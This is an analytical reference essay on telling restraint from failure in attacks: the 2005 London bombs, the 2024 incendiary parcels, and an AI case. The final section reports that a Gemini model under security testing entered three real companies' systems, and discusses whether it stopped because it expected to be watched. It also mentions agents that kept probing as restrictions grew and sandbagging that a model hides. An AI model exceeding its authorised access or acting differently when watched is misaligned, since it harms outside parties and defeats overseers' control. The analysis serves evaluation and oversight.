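On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network, four men set off home-made bombs on three of the city's underground trains and a bus. The detonators fired, but none of the main charges exploded, and nobody died. At their trial in 2007 the men admitted making the devices but said they had built them to fail. Their claim was easier to test than the story of the emptied cases at Kasumigaseki, because the police had the devices, the flat where the men had prepared the materials, and much of the packaging.

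The fullest public account is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ibrahim and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2016), a ruling on whether the trial was fair. The four men were Muktar Said Ibrahim, Yassin Omar, Ramzi Mohammed and Hussain Osman. A fifth, Manfo Asiedu, abandoned his device in a park. The four fled. On 22 July, police on the underground shot dead a man they had mistaken for Osman. Police arrested Omar in Birmingham on 27 July, Ibrahim and Mohammed in west London on 29 July, and Osman in Rome on 30 July.

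While the men were free, the police had to judge whether they would try again. Later tests suggested that a single fault, a mixture that was too weak, had most likely stopped all four bombs. If the men had meant to kill, they therefore had only one fault to correct before they could do so, whereas Aum's biologists had several. The police had also found far more raw material than the five devices needed. The officer in charge later described "a very real fear that another attack could be mounted". If the bombs were a hoax, the men were much less dangerous.

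### The two stories

Ibrahim, Omar and Mohammed told the jury that the devices were a protest against the Iraq war. They said they had first planned to leave them unattended in public places, but decided after 7 July to set off the detonators while making sure that the main charges would not explode. In this version of the restraint reading, the attackers decided before the attack to hold back and built the devices accordingly.

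The prosecution argued that the bombs failed through incompetence. Prosecutor Nigel Sweeney told the jury that the failure "owed nothing to the intentions of the defendants", The Washington Times (2007) reported. Experts for both sides agreed that the bombs could not have worked as built, so the central question at trial was whether the flaw was deliberate.

The group had started buying materials in April, and the defendants' own account also put the plan before 7 July. Both points count against a third theory, that the attack was a botched and hurried imitation of the 7 July bombings. The Irish Times' *London bomb plot trial gets underway* reports that Londoners had wondered about this in 2005.

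### The preparation

Between April and July, Ibrahim, Omar and Asiedu bought the main ingredient in bulk and asked for a stronger grade than they could get. The group then spent more than 200 hours strengthening it, according to a rota. Someone had written a strength figure on 36 of the empty bottles. The prosecution argued that the makers believed they had reached the strength needed for an explosion.

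All of this is what we would expect from people trying to build a working bomb, and most of it would have been no use to people who only wanted a bang and a realistic appearance. The prosecution's expert pointed out that a hoax needed no strengthening, and nobody looking at a rucksack can tell how strong its contents are. The labels are even better evidence than the work itself, because the makers wrote them for their own use and had no obvious reason to deceive each other. The Court of Appeal called them "devastating evidence" when the men sought to appeal in 2008.

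The defendants replied that they had strengthened the ingredient and then watered it down. If so, the labels are as likely if the attack was a hoax as if it was meant to kill. But few hoaxers would do weeks of work only to undo it, and the dilution should have left traces. Dr Black, an academic who was the Crown's expert on the residue, found that its composition ruled out dilution with London tap water. The European Court of Human Rights notes that the defence expert did not dispute this.

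The Court of Appeal's *R -v- Asiedu* (2015), a later ruling on the fifth man, adds two points against the dilution story. First, the defendants said they had thrown away much of the strengthened material, but traces in the residue were consistent with the group having used everything it had bought. Second, Ibrahim mentioned dilution only once the trial was under way. In the written defence he served before the trial, he had said the deliberate flaw was in a different part of the device.

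The same ruling revealed a weakness in the scientific evidence. Before the trial, scientists at the Forensic Explosives Laboratory had criticised Black's first report for claiming more than his data supported. He issued corrections, but the prosecution did not give the defence the two documents containing the criticisms until 2013, more than five years after the trial. The judges called this a clear failure of duty. They concluded, without rehearing the science, that the criticisms did not undermine Black's findings on anything still in dispute. The critics had written before anyone mentioned dilution, so they had not assessed his work on it. The labels, which anyone could read, therefore deserve somewhat more weight than his finding on dilution.

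### Metal fragments and farewell messages

The men had packed metal fragments around the main charges. The 2008 judges said these could have had no purpose except to kill and maim. That goes slightly too far, since a hoaxer might add fragments so that the police would take the device seriously afterwards. But someone who wanted only a noise would have had a good reason not to put loose metal near a working detonator. The fragments are therefore evidence of intent to murder rather than a hoax, though weaker evidence than the labels.

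The value of Mohammed's farewell letter as evidence depends on when he wrote it. A witness said Mohammed's brother gave him the letter on 21 July to pass on to Mohammed's partner. Mohammed said he wrote it on the 23rd, after the police shooting, because he expected to be shot too. A letter written before the attack would be very hard to reconcile with a hoax, but a fugitive might have written one on the 23rd whether or not the attack was a hoax. The paper came from the same pad the bomb-makers had used, which Mohammed called a coincidence.

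The prosecution also argued that the group had filmed a suicide video. The evidence was a tripod with two defendants' fingerprints on it or its box, an empty camera box, and a camera that Osman had with him in Rome. Nobody found a video. Protesters might also film an explanation of what they were about to do, so this evidence is worth little without the recording.

The jury heard that Omar had defended suicide bombings and that Ibrahim had left Britain in late 2004 to fight abroad. These facts make a murder plot more likely, but they do not explain why the bombs failed.

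### Flight, silence and first accounts

All four men fled. *'21 July bombers planned London carnage'* (Dean, Gammell and Bingham, 2007) reports the prosecution's claim that one left London disguised in a burka. Their flight does not show which story is true, because the men would have had to run whether their bombs had failed or they had staged a fake bombing two weeks after a massacre.

Their silence is more informative, because a protest needs the public to know what it is about. As the 2008 judges observed, none of the men explained themselves to the police, the press or the public before the first arrest. They had good reason to stay hidden after the shooting, but they could have sent an anonymous message without surrendering. They also seem to have planned poorly for surviving. The Court of Appeal noted in 2015 that cameras had recorded some of the men undisguised and that one had left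 clear evidence of his identity in his rucksack. A suicide bomber would have had less reason to worry about either than a hoaxer who expected to get away, though a careless hoaxer might have made the same mistakes.

After the arrests in England, the police urgently questioned the suspects before they had seen a lawyer, to find out whether the public was still in danger. In these "safety interviews", Omar gave a false account of the other suspects. Ibrahim had admitted on arrest that he "did do the bus", but in his interview he denied knowing anything about explosives. Mohammed denied any involvement. None of them said it was a hoax, although the trial judge, Adrian Fulford, remarked that the word "hoax" alone would have summed up their defence. The men later explained that they had feared violence, distrusted the police or wanted to protect one another.

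Fulford told the jury that a lie is not in itself evidence of guilt, and that they must ignore any lie that might have an innocent explanation, such as the men's fear of admitting to a hoax. He also told them not to hold it against the three that they had not mentioned the hoax in the safety interviews. His direction on lies is close to reasoning with a likelihood ratio, because a lie counts against a suspect only if it is more probable when he is guilty than when he is innocent. The 2008 judges said that the interviews alone were enough to destroy the hoax defence. That seems too strong, since a frightened hoaxer would also have had reasons to lie.

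According to the 2015 ruling, the defendants first claimed the attack was a hoax in late 2006, shortly before the trial. That is true of their written defences, but Osman had said something similar within days of his arrest. RTÉ's *London bomb suspect denies intention to kill* reported his lawyer's statement that he had not meant to kill anyone, and The Independent carried an Italian news agency's account of his interrogation in Rome, in which he said the same. The lateness of the claim therefore counts less against Osman than against the other three, although he was fighting extradition and so already had a motive to deny intent. He also reportedly described the attack as a reaction to the hostility that followed 7 July, which might explain the date but not the purchases in April.

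After Ibrahim had given evidence at the trial, Asiedu turned on the other defendants and told the jury that the bombs were real and that he had found this out only just before the attack. This is weak evidence, because blaming the others helped his own defence. His guilty plea that November is better evidence, because it brought him a 33-year sentence, though it also spared him a retrial for conspiracy to murder. He admitted that he had agreed in March to help make bombs. He also said that he learned of the suicide mission the night before, refused to be one of the bombers, and still helped to mix the materials for one device. If that is true, the fifth bomb stayed in the park because Asiedu held back, and the other four failed because of a mistake.

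### The verdicts and the appeals

On 9 July 2007 the jury unanimously convicted Ibrahim, Omar, Mohammed and Osman of conspiracy to murder. It could not agree about Asiedu or a sixth defendant, Adel Yahya, and both later pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Fulford sentenced the four to life imprisonment with a minimum of forty years. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that he said at least fifty people would have died if the bombs had gone off.

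The New Zealand Herald quotes him as calling the plot "a viable, indeed a very nearly successful, attempt at mass murder", although the experts had agreed that the bombs were not viable. Both can be right, because the bombs could not have exploded as built but the plan needed only one correction.

The Court of Appeal refused the four men permission to appeal in April 2008 and called their defence "ludicrous". BBC News' *21 July plotters lose appeal bid* (2008) quotes the presiding judge, Sir Igor Judge, as attributing London's escape to "sheer good fortune". The passengers were fortunate, but on the jury's verdict the bombs failed through their makers' incompetence in preparing the mixture, rather than outside interference.

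In 2016 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by fifteen votes to two that using the safety interviews had not made the trial of Ibrahim, Omar and Mohammed unfair (Scottish Legal News, *Three of four attempted London bombers’ article 6 rights not violated*). The court did not reconsider whether the bombs were a hoax.

A fourth applicant, Ismail Abdurahman, had sheltered Osman. He told the police that Osman had described pressing the button and nothing happening, which would be an odd description if the device had worked as Osman intended. But this account should carry little weight here. It is second-hand, and it was evidence in Abdurahman's own separate trial. The police also took his statement without cautioning him, after they had realised that he might be incriminating himself. The court found by eleven votes to six that there had been a breach of his right to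 a fair trial.

### Testing a claim of deliberate failure

The best evidence against a claim of deliberate failure is preparation that took a lot of effort, that a real attack needed, and that would not have made a fake more convincing. The work on the mixture meets all three conditions. The fragments meet only the second, because they took little effort to add and might have made a fake look more real.

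The table gives rough probabilities of the main evidence under the murder story and two versions of the hoax. In the plain version, the men only ever wanted a realistic-looking device that made a noise. In the elaborate version, they made the mixture strong enough to explode and then diluted it. The numbers are invented, like those in the hospital example.

| Evidence | Meant to kill | Plain hoax | Elaborate hoax |
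|---|---|---|---|
| All four main charges failed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strengthening work and labels | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Metal fragments | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Farewell letter, allowing for doubt about its date | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No message before the first arrest | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lies in the first interviews | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first row favours the hoax, because people who mean to kill sometimes succeed. All four bombs had the same design, so their failures count as roughly one failure, not four. Multiplied together, the ratios in all seven rows favour the murder story over the plain hoax by about 390 to 1. They favour it over the elaborate hoax by only about 5 to 1, because someone who did all the real work and then spoiled the result would leave the same rota, labels and fragments.

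But the elaborate hoax is much less likely to begin with. If one hoaxer in twenty would go to that trouble, the evidence favours murder by about 108 to 1. Including Black's finding on dilution raises the ratio to about 970 to 1, if that finding is nine times as probable under the murder story. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the defence even without his finding. These figures are all probably too high, because multiplying treats the rows as independent, and the same fear may have caused both the silence and the lies.

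If a hoaxer prepares exactly as a bomber would, the preparation is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and investigators have to look for the step that made the device harmless. Here that step would have been the dilution, but the residue showed no sign of it. The London defendants also had good reason to point to such a step, unlike an AI model that fails a test on purpose and hides it. A real hoaxer could easily protect himself by leaving a dated explanation of the flaw with a lawyer or friend before setting out. The courts' accounts of the evidence mention no such explanation.

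## The parcel fires of July 2024: a failed attack or a test run

On 19 July 2024 somebody posted four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Three of them caught fire over the next three days, in Germany, Poland and Britain, injuring nobody. Some officials suggested that the attackers had wanted only a small result, because they were testing a route for later attacks on aircraft bound for North America. Other officials thought only a delayed flight had prevented a disaster. After the London attack, the defendants themselves had said they never meant to do serious harm.

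### What happened to the parcels

The table follows the account of the Lithuanian prosecutors, which VSD, Lithuania's State Security Department, published in 2026.

| Destination | Transport | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | DHL, by air | Caught fire at Leipzig airport early on 20 July, shortly before staff loaded it for its next flight |
| Poland | DPD, by lorry | Caught fire in the lorry on the night of 21 July |
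| Britain | DHL, by air | Caught fire about a day later in a warehouse near Birmingham |
| Poland | DPD, by lorry | Did not ignite; officers seized it |

Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland say the fourth parcel failed to go off because of a technical fault. The Moscow Times' *Russia's GRU Behind Airport Parcel Bombing Plot, European Intelligence Believes* (2025) reports that officers intercepted it first, which would mean it failed because of interference rather than the attackers' incompetence. The prosecutors are the better source because they had the device.

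Polish prosecutors put the total damage at 2.9 million zloty (about €690,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026). The Lithuanian indictment's figures, listed by country in Jauns.lv's *DHL direktors*, add up to less, about €588,000. Both totals are small compared with the loss of a cargo plane and its crew.

Prosecutors in both countries allege that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was behind the parcels. The Kremlin denies it. Reuters' *Sex toys and exploding cosmetics* (2025) quotes Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying "We know nothing about it."

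The group had apparently tried once before. *Crossing NATO Lines*, by Flis, Gielewska and colleagues, reconstructs that attempt from documents and conversations with unnamed officials. On 28 June a recruit had four parcels ready in a rented flat in Vilnius, but the courier who was supposed to post them got lost and never found the address. A handler giving orders over Telegram then called the operation off. The attempt failed because one courier was incompetent, so we can infer little from it about the planners' ability.

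### Chance or design

In October 2024 Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, told parliament that the Leipzig parcel had burned on the ground only by chance, and that the plane might have crashed if the parcel had burned in flight (ČT24's *Výbuchy ve skladech DHL organizovali Rusové napojení na rozvědku, tvrdí Litva*). ABC News' *Western officials suspect Russia was behind a plot to put incendiary packages* carried a German news agency's report that the connecting flight was late. In 2026 a DHL security manager testified at a trial in Vilnius that the plane should have left at 5.30 and that the parcel ignited at 5.43 (Diena.lt's *Padegamųjų siuntų byloje apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų*). Thirteen minutes after a punctual departure, the plane might still have been taxiing, or it might have just taken off.

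Polish officials put more weight on a test. Later that October a prosecutor said that the group's goal was "also to test the transfer channel for such parcels", which it ultimately meant to send to the United States and Canada, according to the BBC's *Mystery fires were Russian 'test runs' to target cargo flights to US*. The word "also" means that the prosecutor described the test as one aim among several. Unnamed security officials went further in The Wall Street Journal, saying that the parcels to Britain appeared to be a "test run" for getting such devices onto planes to North America. ASIS International's *European Cargo Fires Linked to Russian Plot Against United States, Canada* repeats the remark.

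If the fires were a test, the senders intended the small damage, or at least accepted it, because they wanted information. The next attack would come on a different route and do far more harm. The best defence would be to change whatever the senders had learned about, starting with the DHL X-ray checks their parcels had passed. If the senders were trying to bring down a plane, the small damage was luck. They could try the same European route again the following week, and if the plane left on time, the parcel could ignite in flight. After a test, a quiet autumn could be a period of preparation, but after a failed attack it would more likely mean that arrests and stricter checks had worked.

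The two readings are compatible, since a planner might send live devices by air freight as a test without caring whether they destroyed a plane. But Haldenwang's remarks apply only to the parcels that flew. The two parcels for Poland went by road, so an attempt to crash an aircraft cannot explain the whole operation.

A third possibility is that the fires were sabotage and mostly worked. Polish prosecutors say the defendants aimed to destabilise logistics and aviation and to influence attitudes to the war in Ukraine. Lithuanian prosecutors link several of the coordinators to a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius two months earlier. If the aim was to cause fires, alarm and expense, three of the four parcels succeeded and only one failure needs explaining. In that case, we should expect more fires in shops and warehouses, whether or not anybody was planning to attack transatlantic flights.

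### The evidence for a test

The best evidence concerns parcels that the group sent after the fires. Polish prosecutors say that it posted two "test shipments" from Warsaw to the United States and Canada to check logistics and delivery times, especially by air. Investigators later found two more parcels in Amsterdam with the same destinations. *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026), a statement from Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes the Amsterdam parcels as suspected tests too.

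Most details of the parcels' contents come from the press. The Moscow Times, citing two German broadcasters and a newspaper, reports that the Warsaw parcels were sent in early August with tracking devices inside and no incendiaries. Reuters, citing Polish prosecutors, mentions sports shoes and clothes. Both may be right, since the senders could have packed the trackers with the shoes and clothes.

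The instructions to recruits are weaker evidence. According to the Polish indictment, as reported by the Ukrainian news site Zaxid.net, one defendant recorded what was in the parcels and passed the information on. In Vilnius, a defendant named Daniil Jencius testified that a man he knew as Tomas told him to collect a bag of goods in Kaunas, clean and photograph the goods, send him the picture and hide the bag in some bushes. These tasks could have been meant to gather information, but anyone who pays strangers to move packages also needs proof that they have done it. The recruits are also poorly placed to explain the purpose. According to Adevărul's *Oamenii obișnuiți care fac treburile murdare ale Rusiei*, Lithuanian security files describe people who carried out single errands and might know almost nothing of the rest.

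The evidence for who gave the orders comes partly from the court record and partly from anonymous sources. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the court in Warsaw heard earlier statements by Vladyslav D., a Ukrainian defendant. In them he described activating the devices and said that a handler called "Warrior", who had information about his relatives in Ukraine, had forced him to do it. Unnamed European officials told Flis and colleagues that somebody at GRU headquarters operated Warrior's account.

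The court documents support the claim that the August parcels were a test of the Atlantic route, although an indictment is only an accusation. The public evidence that the July fires were also a test consists of the Polish prosecutor's statement and remarks by unnamed officials. The order of events makes that claim plausible but does not establish it, because planners whose attack on a European flight had just failed might also turn to a new route and study it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planners would send the August parcels with probability 0.6 if July had been a test and 0.3 if it had been a failed attack. The August parcels would then only double the odds that July was a test.

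Investigators also seized explosives that were ready for use and more powerful than anything in the parcels. An attacker doing a test run might hold back a stronger weapon, for the same reason that the hospital intruder might save a working key. But prosecutors say only that these explosives may have been intended for other attacks, and nobody has shown that the people who planned the parcel fires could have used the explosives in July.

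### Charges and trials

Polish prosecutors indicted five men in January 2026, four Ukrainians and one Russian, and their trial opened in Warsaw that March. They could face life in prison. Lithuanian prosecutors sent a separate case against five other men to court in February, and Euronews (2026) reported the start of that trial in Vilnius on 17 April. The charges in Vilnius are committing acts of terror and belonging to an organised terrorist group, according to The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026). Investigators have identified 22 suspects in all. Poland has asked Azerbaijan to extradite one of them, Yaroslav M., a Russian whom Flis and colleagues describe as a middle manager working for the GRU. British police arrested a Romanian man at Stansted airport in April 2025 over the Birmingham fire.

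Both trials were still under way in November 2026, with no verdict reported. UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases* reports that all ten defendants deny the terrorism charges and say they did not knowingly work for Russian intelligence. Jencius, for example, admitted the errands but said he had not known he was working for a terrorist group. Gazeta.pl's *Na zlecenie Rosji przygotowywał paczki z zapalnikami. Ukrainiec skazany na więzienie* reports that a German court sentenced a Ukrainian man to one year and three months for preparing attacks on parcel transport for Russian services. Without evidence linking the cases, that conviction should not count as a verdict on the parcels from Vilnius.

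Convictions might not settle whether the fires were a failed attack or a test run, because a court can find that a man posted an incendiary parcel without deciding what his handlers hoped to learn from it. The Warsaw court is more likely to address that question, because the indictment accuses two of the men of preparing later attacks on the route to North America.

### Philippine Airlines Flight 434

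An older case shows what convincing evidence of a test looks like. On 11 December 1994, a bomb exploded under a seat on Philippine Airlines Flight 434, between Cebu and Tokyo. It killed one passenger, Haruki Ikegami, and injured ten others, but the crew landed the damaged plane on Okinawa. The bomber had boarded in Manila and got off at Cebu. An investigator that week would reasonably have concluded that he had tried to destroy the plane and failed.

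The evidence that the bombing was a test run emerged by accident less than four weeks later, when a fire broke out in a Manila flat on the night of 6 January 1995. Police found bomb-making materials and a laptop belonging to Ramzi Yousef, who was already wanted for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Files on the laptop contained a plan to bomb about a dozen American airliners, with flight schedules that would let each bomber leave the plane at a stopover, as the man on Flight 434 had done. The attacks were about two weeks away. Yousef was arrested in Pakistan that February, and a New York jury convicted him in 1996. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), the federal appeals court described both the Flight 434 bombing and the bombing of a Manila cinema ten days earlier as tests.

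The files are good evidence because the plotters made them for their own use, as they did the strength labels on the bottles in London. The files also described a larger plan that relied on the method Yousef had just tried. They deserve more weight than the confession of his accomplice Abdul Hakim Murad, who said that the Philippine police had tortured him. No comparable document about the July parcels is public.

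Yousef's test killed a man and could have killed everybody on board. So an attacker running a test may not keep the harm small, and the Polish prosecutor and Haldenwang could both be right about Leipzig.

### The limited probe

States also test each other. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied crises in which one state had challenged another despite the risk of retaliation. They found that the form of the challenge depended on what the challenger believed about the defender. A challenger that expects no resistance may simply take what it wants, while one that is unsure may begin with a limited probe, a small challenge that it can easily reverse or expand. The challenger then withdraws with little loss if the defender responds firmly, or goes further if the response is weak.

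China's shelling of Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, shows how this can work. When the bombardment began in August 1958, it was unclear how far the United States would go to defend the island. American warships began escorting Taiwanese supply convoys, and Mao Zedong ordered his gunners not to fire on the American ships. He could stop the shelling whenever he chose, and he suspended it that October.

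The Moscow Times, citing The New York Times, reported that senior American officials warned Moscow that they would hold it responsible for "enabling terrorism" if the sabotage caused casualties in the United States. The parcel fires in Europe then stopped. Russia may have made a small challenge, learned the limit from the warning and gone no further. But the police had arrested Vladyslav D. in early August, and DHL had tightened its security, so the fires might have stopped without the warning.

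The July parcels also lacked the control that a limited probe requires. Once the courier had handed them over, nobody in Moscow could recall them or ensure that they burned on the ground, and a crash would have been irreversible. The August parcels were harmless, but they could hardly have tested American resolve, because they were useful only if nobody noticed them. They tested a delivery route instead, and a warning to Moscow would be a poor defence if the planners had already decided to attack.

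### When to call a failure a probe

Almost any failed attack can be described afterwards as a test run, because attackers usually learn something from a failure whether or not they meant to. Aum Shinrikyo switched from liquid to powdered anthrax after its releases at Kameido, but the evidence suggests that it had expected those releases to kill. The test-run explanation can also fit any amount of damage. If nothing burns, the attackers could have been testing the route. If a warehouse burns, they could have been testing the device, and if a plane crashes, the test could be counted as a success. Since the explanation fits all these outcomes equally well, the outcome that occurred is not evidence for it.

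The test-run reading therefore needs evidence that somebody collected information and that the planners used it. A document from before the attempt that describes a larger plan would further strengthen this reading. The three cases compare as follows.

| Evidence | Flight 434 | July fires | August parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger plan | Files on Yousef's laptop | Officials' statements | Alleged in the Polish indictment |
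| Collecting information | News reports would have been enough | No known tracking of the parcels | Trackers, according to the German press |
| Using the information | Plan for about a dozen airliners, using the same method | Possibly, in choosing what to test in August | No later attack known |

On this evidence, the August parcels were very probably a test. The July fires are better described as sabotage that may also have served as a test. The most useful missing fact is when the senders meant each parcel to burn. If they meant both parcels for Britain to ignite in flight, the fires on the ground were failures, and Haldenwang was right that luck prevented a crash. If they chose times when the parcels should have been in a depot, they were avoiding a crash, and the late plane at Leipzig made less difference than it seemed. Messages from before 19 July asking recruits to report how long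 each stage took would be better evidence that the July parcels were a test than anything the group did in August.

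## When an attacker stops: the law of abandoned attempts and Gemini agents in 2026

Once the courier had handed over the parcels from Vilnius, nobody could call them back. Other attackers keep control of the attack until the last moment, and some of them stop. Many legal systems excuse someone who freely gives up an attempted crime, so criminal courts have long had to decide why such people stopped. The hospital example left that question open, because an intruder who stops out of pity can leave the same logs as one who stops out of fear.

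Two incidents in 2026 raised the question for AI agents built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. In May, during a security test, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, and Google says the model stopped each time. In October, agents that their testers identified as Gemini kept trying to get into a research organisation's systems, even as the testers added restrictions.

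### Complete and voluntary

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Section 5.01(4) gives a defence to a person who abandons an attempt in circumstances that show "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". The Code lists what does not count as complete or voluntary.

Giving up is not voluntary if the person stopped even partly because of a new or newly discovered circumstance that made detection more likely or the crime more difficult. A burglar has no defence if he leaves because a police car has parked outside or because the lock is stronger than he expected. Giving up is not complete if the person has only postponed the crime until a better time or switched to a similar victim, so a burglar who decides to come back when the owners are on holiday has no defence either.

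The circumstance must not have been present or apparent when the person began. A burglar who knew about the alarm when he set out may still qualify even if he stopped out of fear.

The drafters gave two reasons for the defence. Someone who freely gives up is probably less dangerous than the attempt suggested, and the prospect of a defence gives people a reason to stop. Because the first reason is a prediction about future behaviour, the Code excludes people who are likely to try again. Once there is some evidence of renunciation, the Code requires the prosecution to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator deciding whether to keep watching a suspect has no reason to give them the same benefit of the doubt.

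### Section 24 and Frank's formula

Section 24 of the German Criminal Code exempts people from punishment for an attempt if they voluntarily give up carrying out the crime or prevent its completion. An attacker who believes he has already done everything needed to complete the crime, such as a poisoner whose victim has drunk the poison, must try to save the victim to qualify.

German courts first ask whether the attacker has made a **failed attempt** (*fehlgeschlagener Versuch*), meaning that he believes he can no longer complete the crime with the means at hand, at least without a substantial break. The law allows no withdrawal from a failed attempt. The term is much narrower than a failed attack in the sense used so far. Because the test depends on the attacker's belief, a burglar who wrongly thinks he can't open a safe has made a failed attempt, while one who wrongly thinks he can open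 it can still withdraw.

If the attempt has not failed in this sense, the court asks whether the attacker stopped voluntarily. The legal scholar Reinhard Frank (1860–1934) proposed a test that German lawyers still learn. An attacker who can say "I will not, though I could" has stopped voluntarily, and one who must say "I cannot, though I would" has not. The first statement corresponds to the restraint reading, and the second covers both incompetence and interference.

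The word "could" is the formula's weakness. A robber who hears a siren could still finish the robbery, but hardly anyone would call his flight voluntary. German courts therefore also ask whether the attacker remained master of his own decision or whether the new risk left him no reasonable choice. The motive doesn't have to be admirable. Shame or a calm calculation that the crime is no longer worth it can be enough.

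A 1993 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows that the law's treatment of an abandoned attempt can differ greatly from a forecast of the attacker's danger. A man had stabbed another to teach him a lesson, accepting that the victim might die, and stopped because he thought he had made his point. The court held that he could still withdraw from the attempted killing. The ruling protects victims by giving such attackers a reason to stop, but this man's stopping is not evidence of scruple, because he already had what he wanted.

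| Why a burglar stops | Model Penal Code | German law | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pities the owner | Voluntary and complete | Voluntary | Probably nothing |
| A police car parks outside | Not voluntary | Usually not voluntary | Another attempt when the street is quiet |
| He believes he cannot open the safe | Not voluntary | Failed attempt | Another attempt with better tools |
| He would rather wait for the owner's holiday | Not complete | Possibly voluntary | Another attempt during the holiday |
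| The safe is empty | Not voluntary | Failed attempt | An attempt on another safe |

German and American law differ most over the holiday, because German courts mainly consider whether the attacker gave up this particular attempt. The American rule is the better guide to whether the attacker will be back.

### Ross v. State

In *Ross v. State* (1992), the Supreme Court of Mississippi had to decide why Sammy Joe Ross had stopped trying to rape a woman. He had forced her into her home at gunpoint. She cried and told him about her young daughter, whose father was dead and who would soon be home from school. Ross said he would not do anything if she had a little girl. He took the woman outside, told her to turn her back, and left. A jury convicted him of attempted rape.

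Mississippi had not adopted the Code's wording. Its statute punished a person who tried to commit a crime and either failed or was prevented, so it did not cover someone who chose to stop. The court overturned the conviction, saying that Ross had neither failed nor been prevented, because the woman had persuaded him to give up of his own free will.

She gave him two possible reasons to leave. A child depended on her, which might have moved him to pity, and somebody was about to arrive, which raised the risk of detection. Under the Model Penal Code, the risk of detection would defeat the defence even if it was only part of his motive. The court relied on his reply, which was about her having a daughter and not about the time, and on how he left. It found no sign that he had panicked and driven off in a hurry.

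I think the court's reading is more likely than the alternative, but the evidence is weaker than the ruling suggests. A frightened man might also prefer to give a kind reason for leaving, and the time he took to walk her outside is little evidence of his motive if he thought he had several minutes. The court could resolve the doubt in his favour. Someone forecasting whether he would attack again would want to know what he did on other occasions when nobody was expected home.

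The case also shows that an attacker's restraint and someone else's interference can overlap. In START's study of terrorist plots, an attack that a victim talked the attacker out of might count as foiled, since somebody intervened. But her success also shows that he could be persuaded, which a locked door would not have shown.

### Three companies in May 2026

TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* describes a May incident that Google disclosed. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models for security risks, was running hacking exercises in a simulated environment when a fault gave the model internet access. The model found public information online, guessed passwords, and got into three outside companies' websites. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the sites were part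 of the test and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped."

In her quoted statement, she doesn't explain why the agents stopped. TechRadar writes that they stopped once they had determined that they were in real companies' systems. Google may have told reporters this separately.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives more detail about the test, without naming Google or any other customer. The scenario measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database, which holds live company data. The model had to explore the company's systems, find keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation, and in most runs the model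 stayed there. In a handful of runs, a model went to the real domain instead. In one of these, it went on to another site with a similar name and found publicly posted login details.

An Irregular spokesperson told reporters that Google's disclosure concerned the same issue as the incidents other AI companies had already reported. It is still unclear how Google's count of three companies fits with Irregular's description of one real domain and one site with a similar name.

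Neither Google's statement nor Irregular's post includes a transcript. Irregular says companies should share transcripts only under a framework agreed in advance. Neither account specifies which version of Gemini was involved, how much it had seen before it stopped, or whether it told anyone. Google says it learned of the incident from Irregular in late July, so any warning the model wrote in May went unnoticed at Google for about two months.

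### Why the model may have stopped

It seems unlikely that the model stopped because the next step was too hard. According to Irregular, the real domain lacked several common protections and most leading models could easily exploit it. This is only indirect evidence about Gemini, which needed only guessed and published passwords to get in, and it doesn't cover the other sites. If the model could have continued, at least three motives for stopping remain possible.

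| Possible motive | What a transcript would probably contain | What to expect in another test |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised that the systems were real | A remark that the site was outside the exercise, followed by a stop with useful data still in reach | It stops again if it recognises the mistake in time |
| It expected somebody to notice | A mention of logs or monitoring shortly before the stop | It goes further where it sees no monitoring |
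| It had nothing left to gain | A search that found nothing relevant, or that found what the task required | It goes further on a site that has something it can use |

The model may also have stopped without deciding to, since a run ends when it reaches its limit. Irregular says these incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps. Google's wording suggests that the model ended the activity itself, but only the transcripts could confirm this.

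No published account addresses whether these stops would meet the legal test for voluntary withdrawal. The analysis below is this reference's own, and the comparison is an analogy because both rules were written for people.

If the model recognised its mistake, it had no criminal purpose to renounce. It would be more like a locksmith hired to test one building who picks the lock of the building next door and leaves when he sees the wrong name on the desk. His leaving shows that he respects the limits of the job once he notices them, but not how quickly he notices, which matters more to the neighbours. The model had entered all three sites before it stopped. In many countries, a human who enters a computer system without permission has already committed a crime, so withdrawing could excuse only what the intruder had meant to do next.

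If the model stopped because it expected detection, the result under the Code would depend on whether the risk was new. An alert that appeared halfway through would make the stop involuntary. A model that assumed from the start that somebody was watching might pass the legal test, because the risk had not changed. It would still be dangerous to leave unwatched, so an evaluator needs a stricter rule than the Code's. The scenario also required the model to try to avoid detection, so backing away from an alarm might have been part of the task.

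If the model had nothing left to gain, its stopping would not be evidence of restraint. It would resemble either the burglar who found the safe empty or the man who stopped once he had made his point with a knife.

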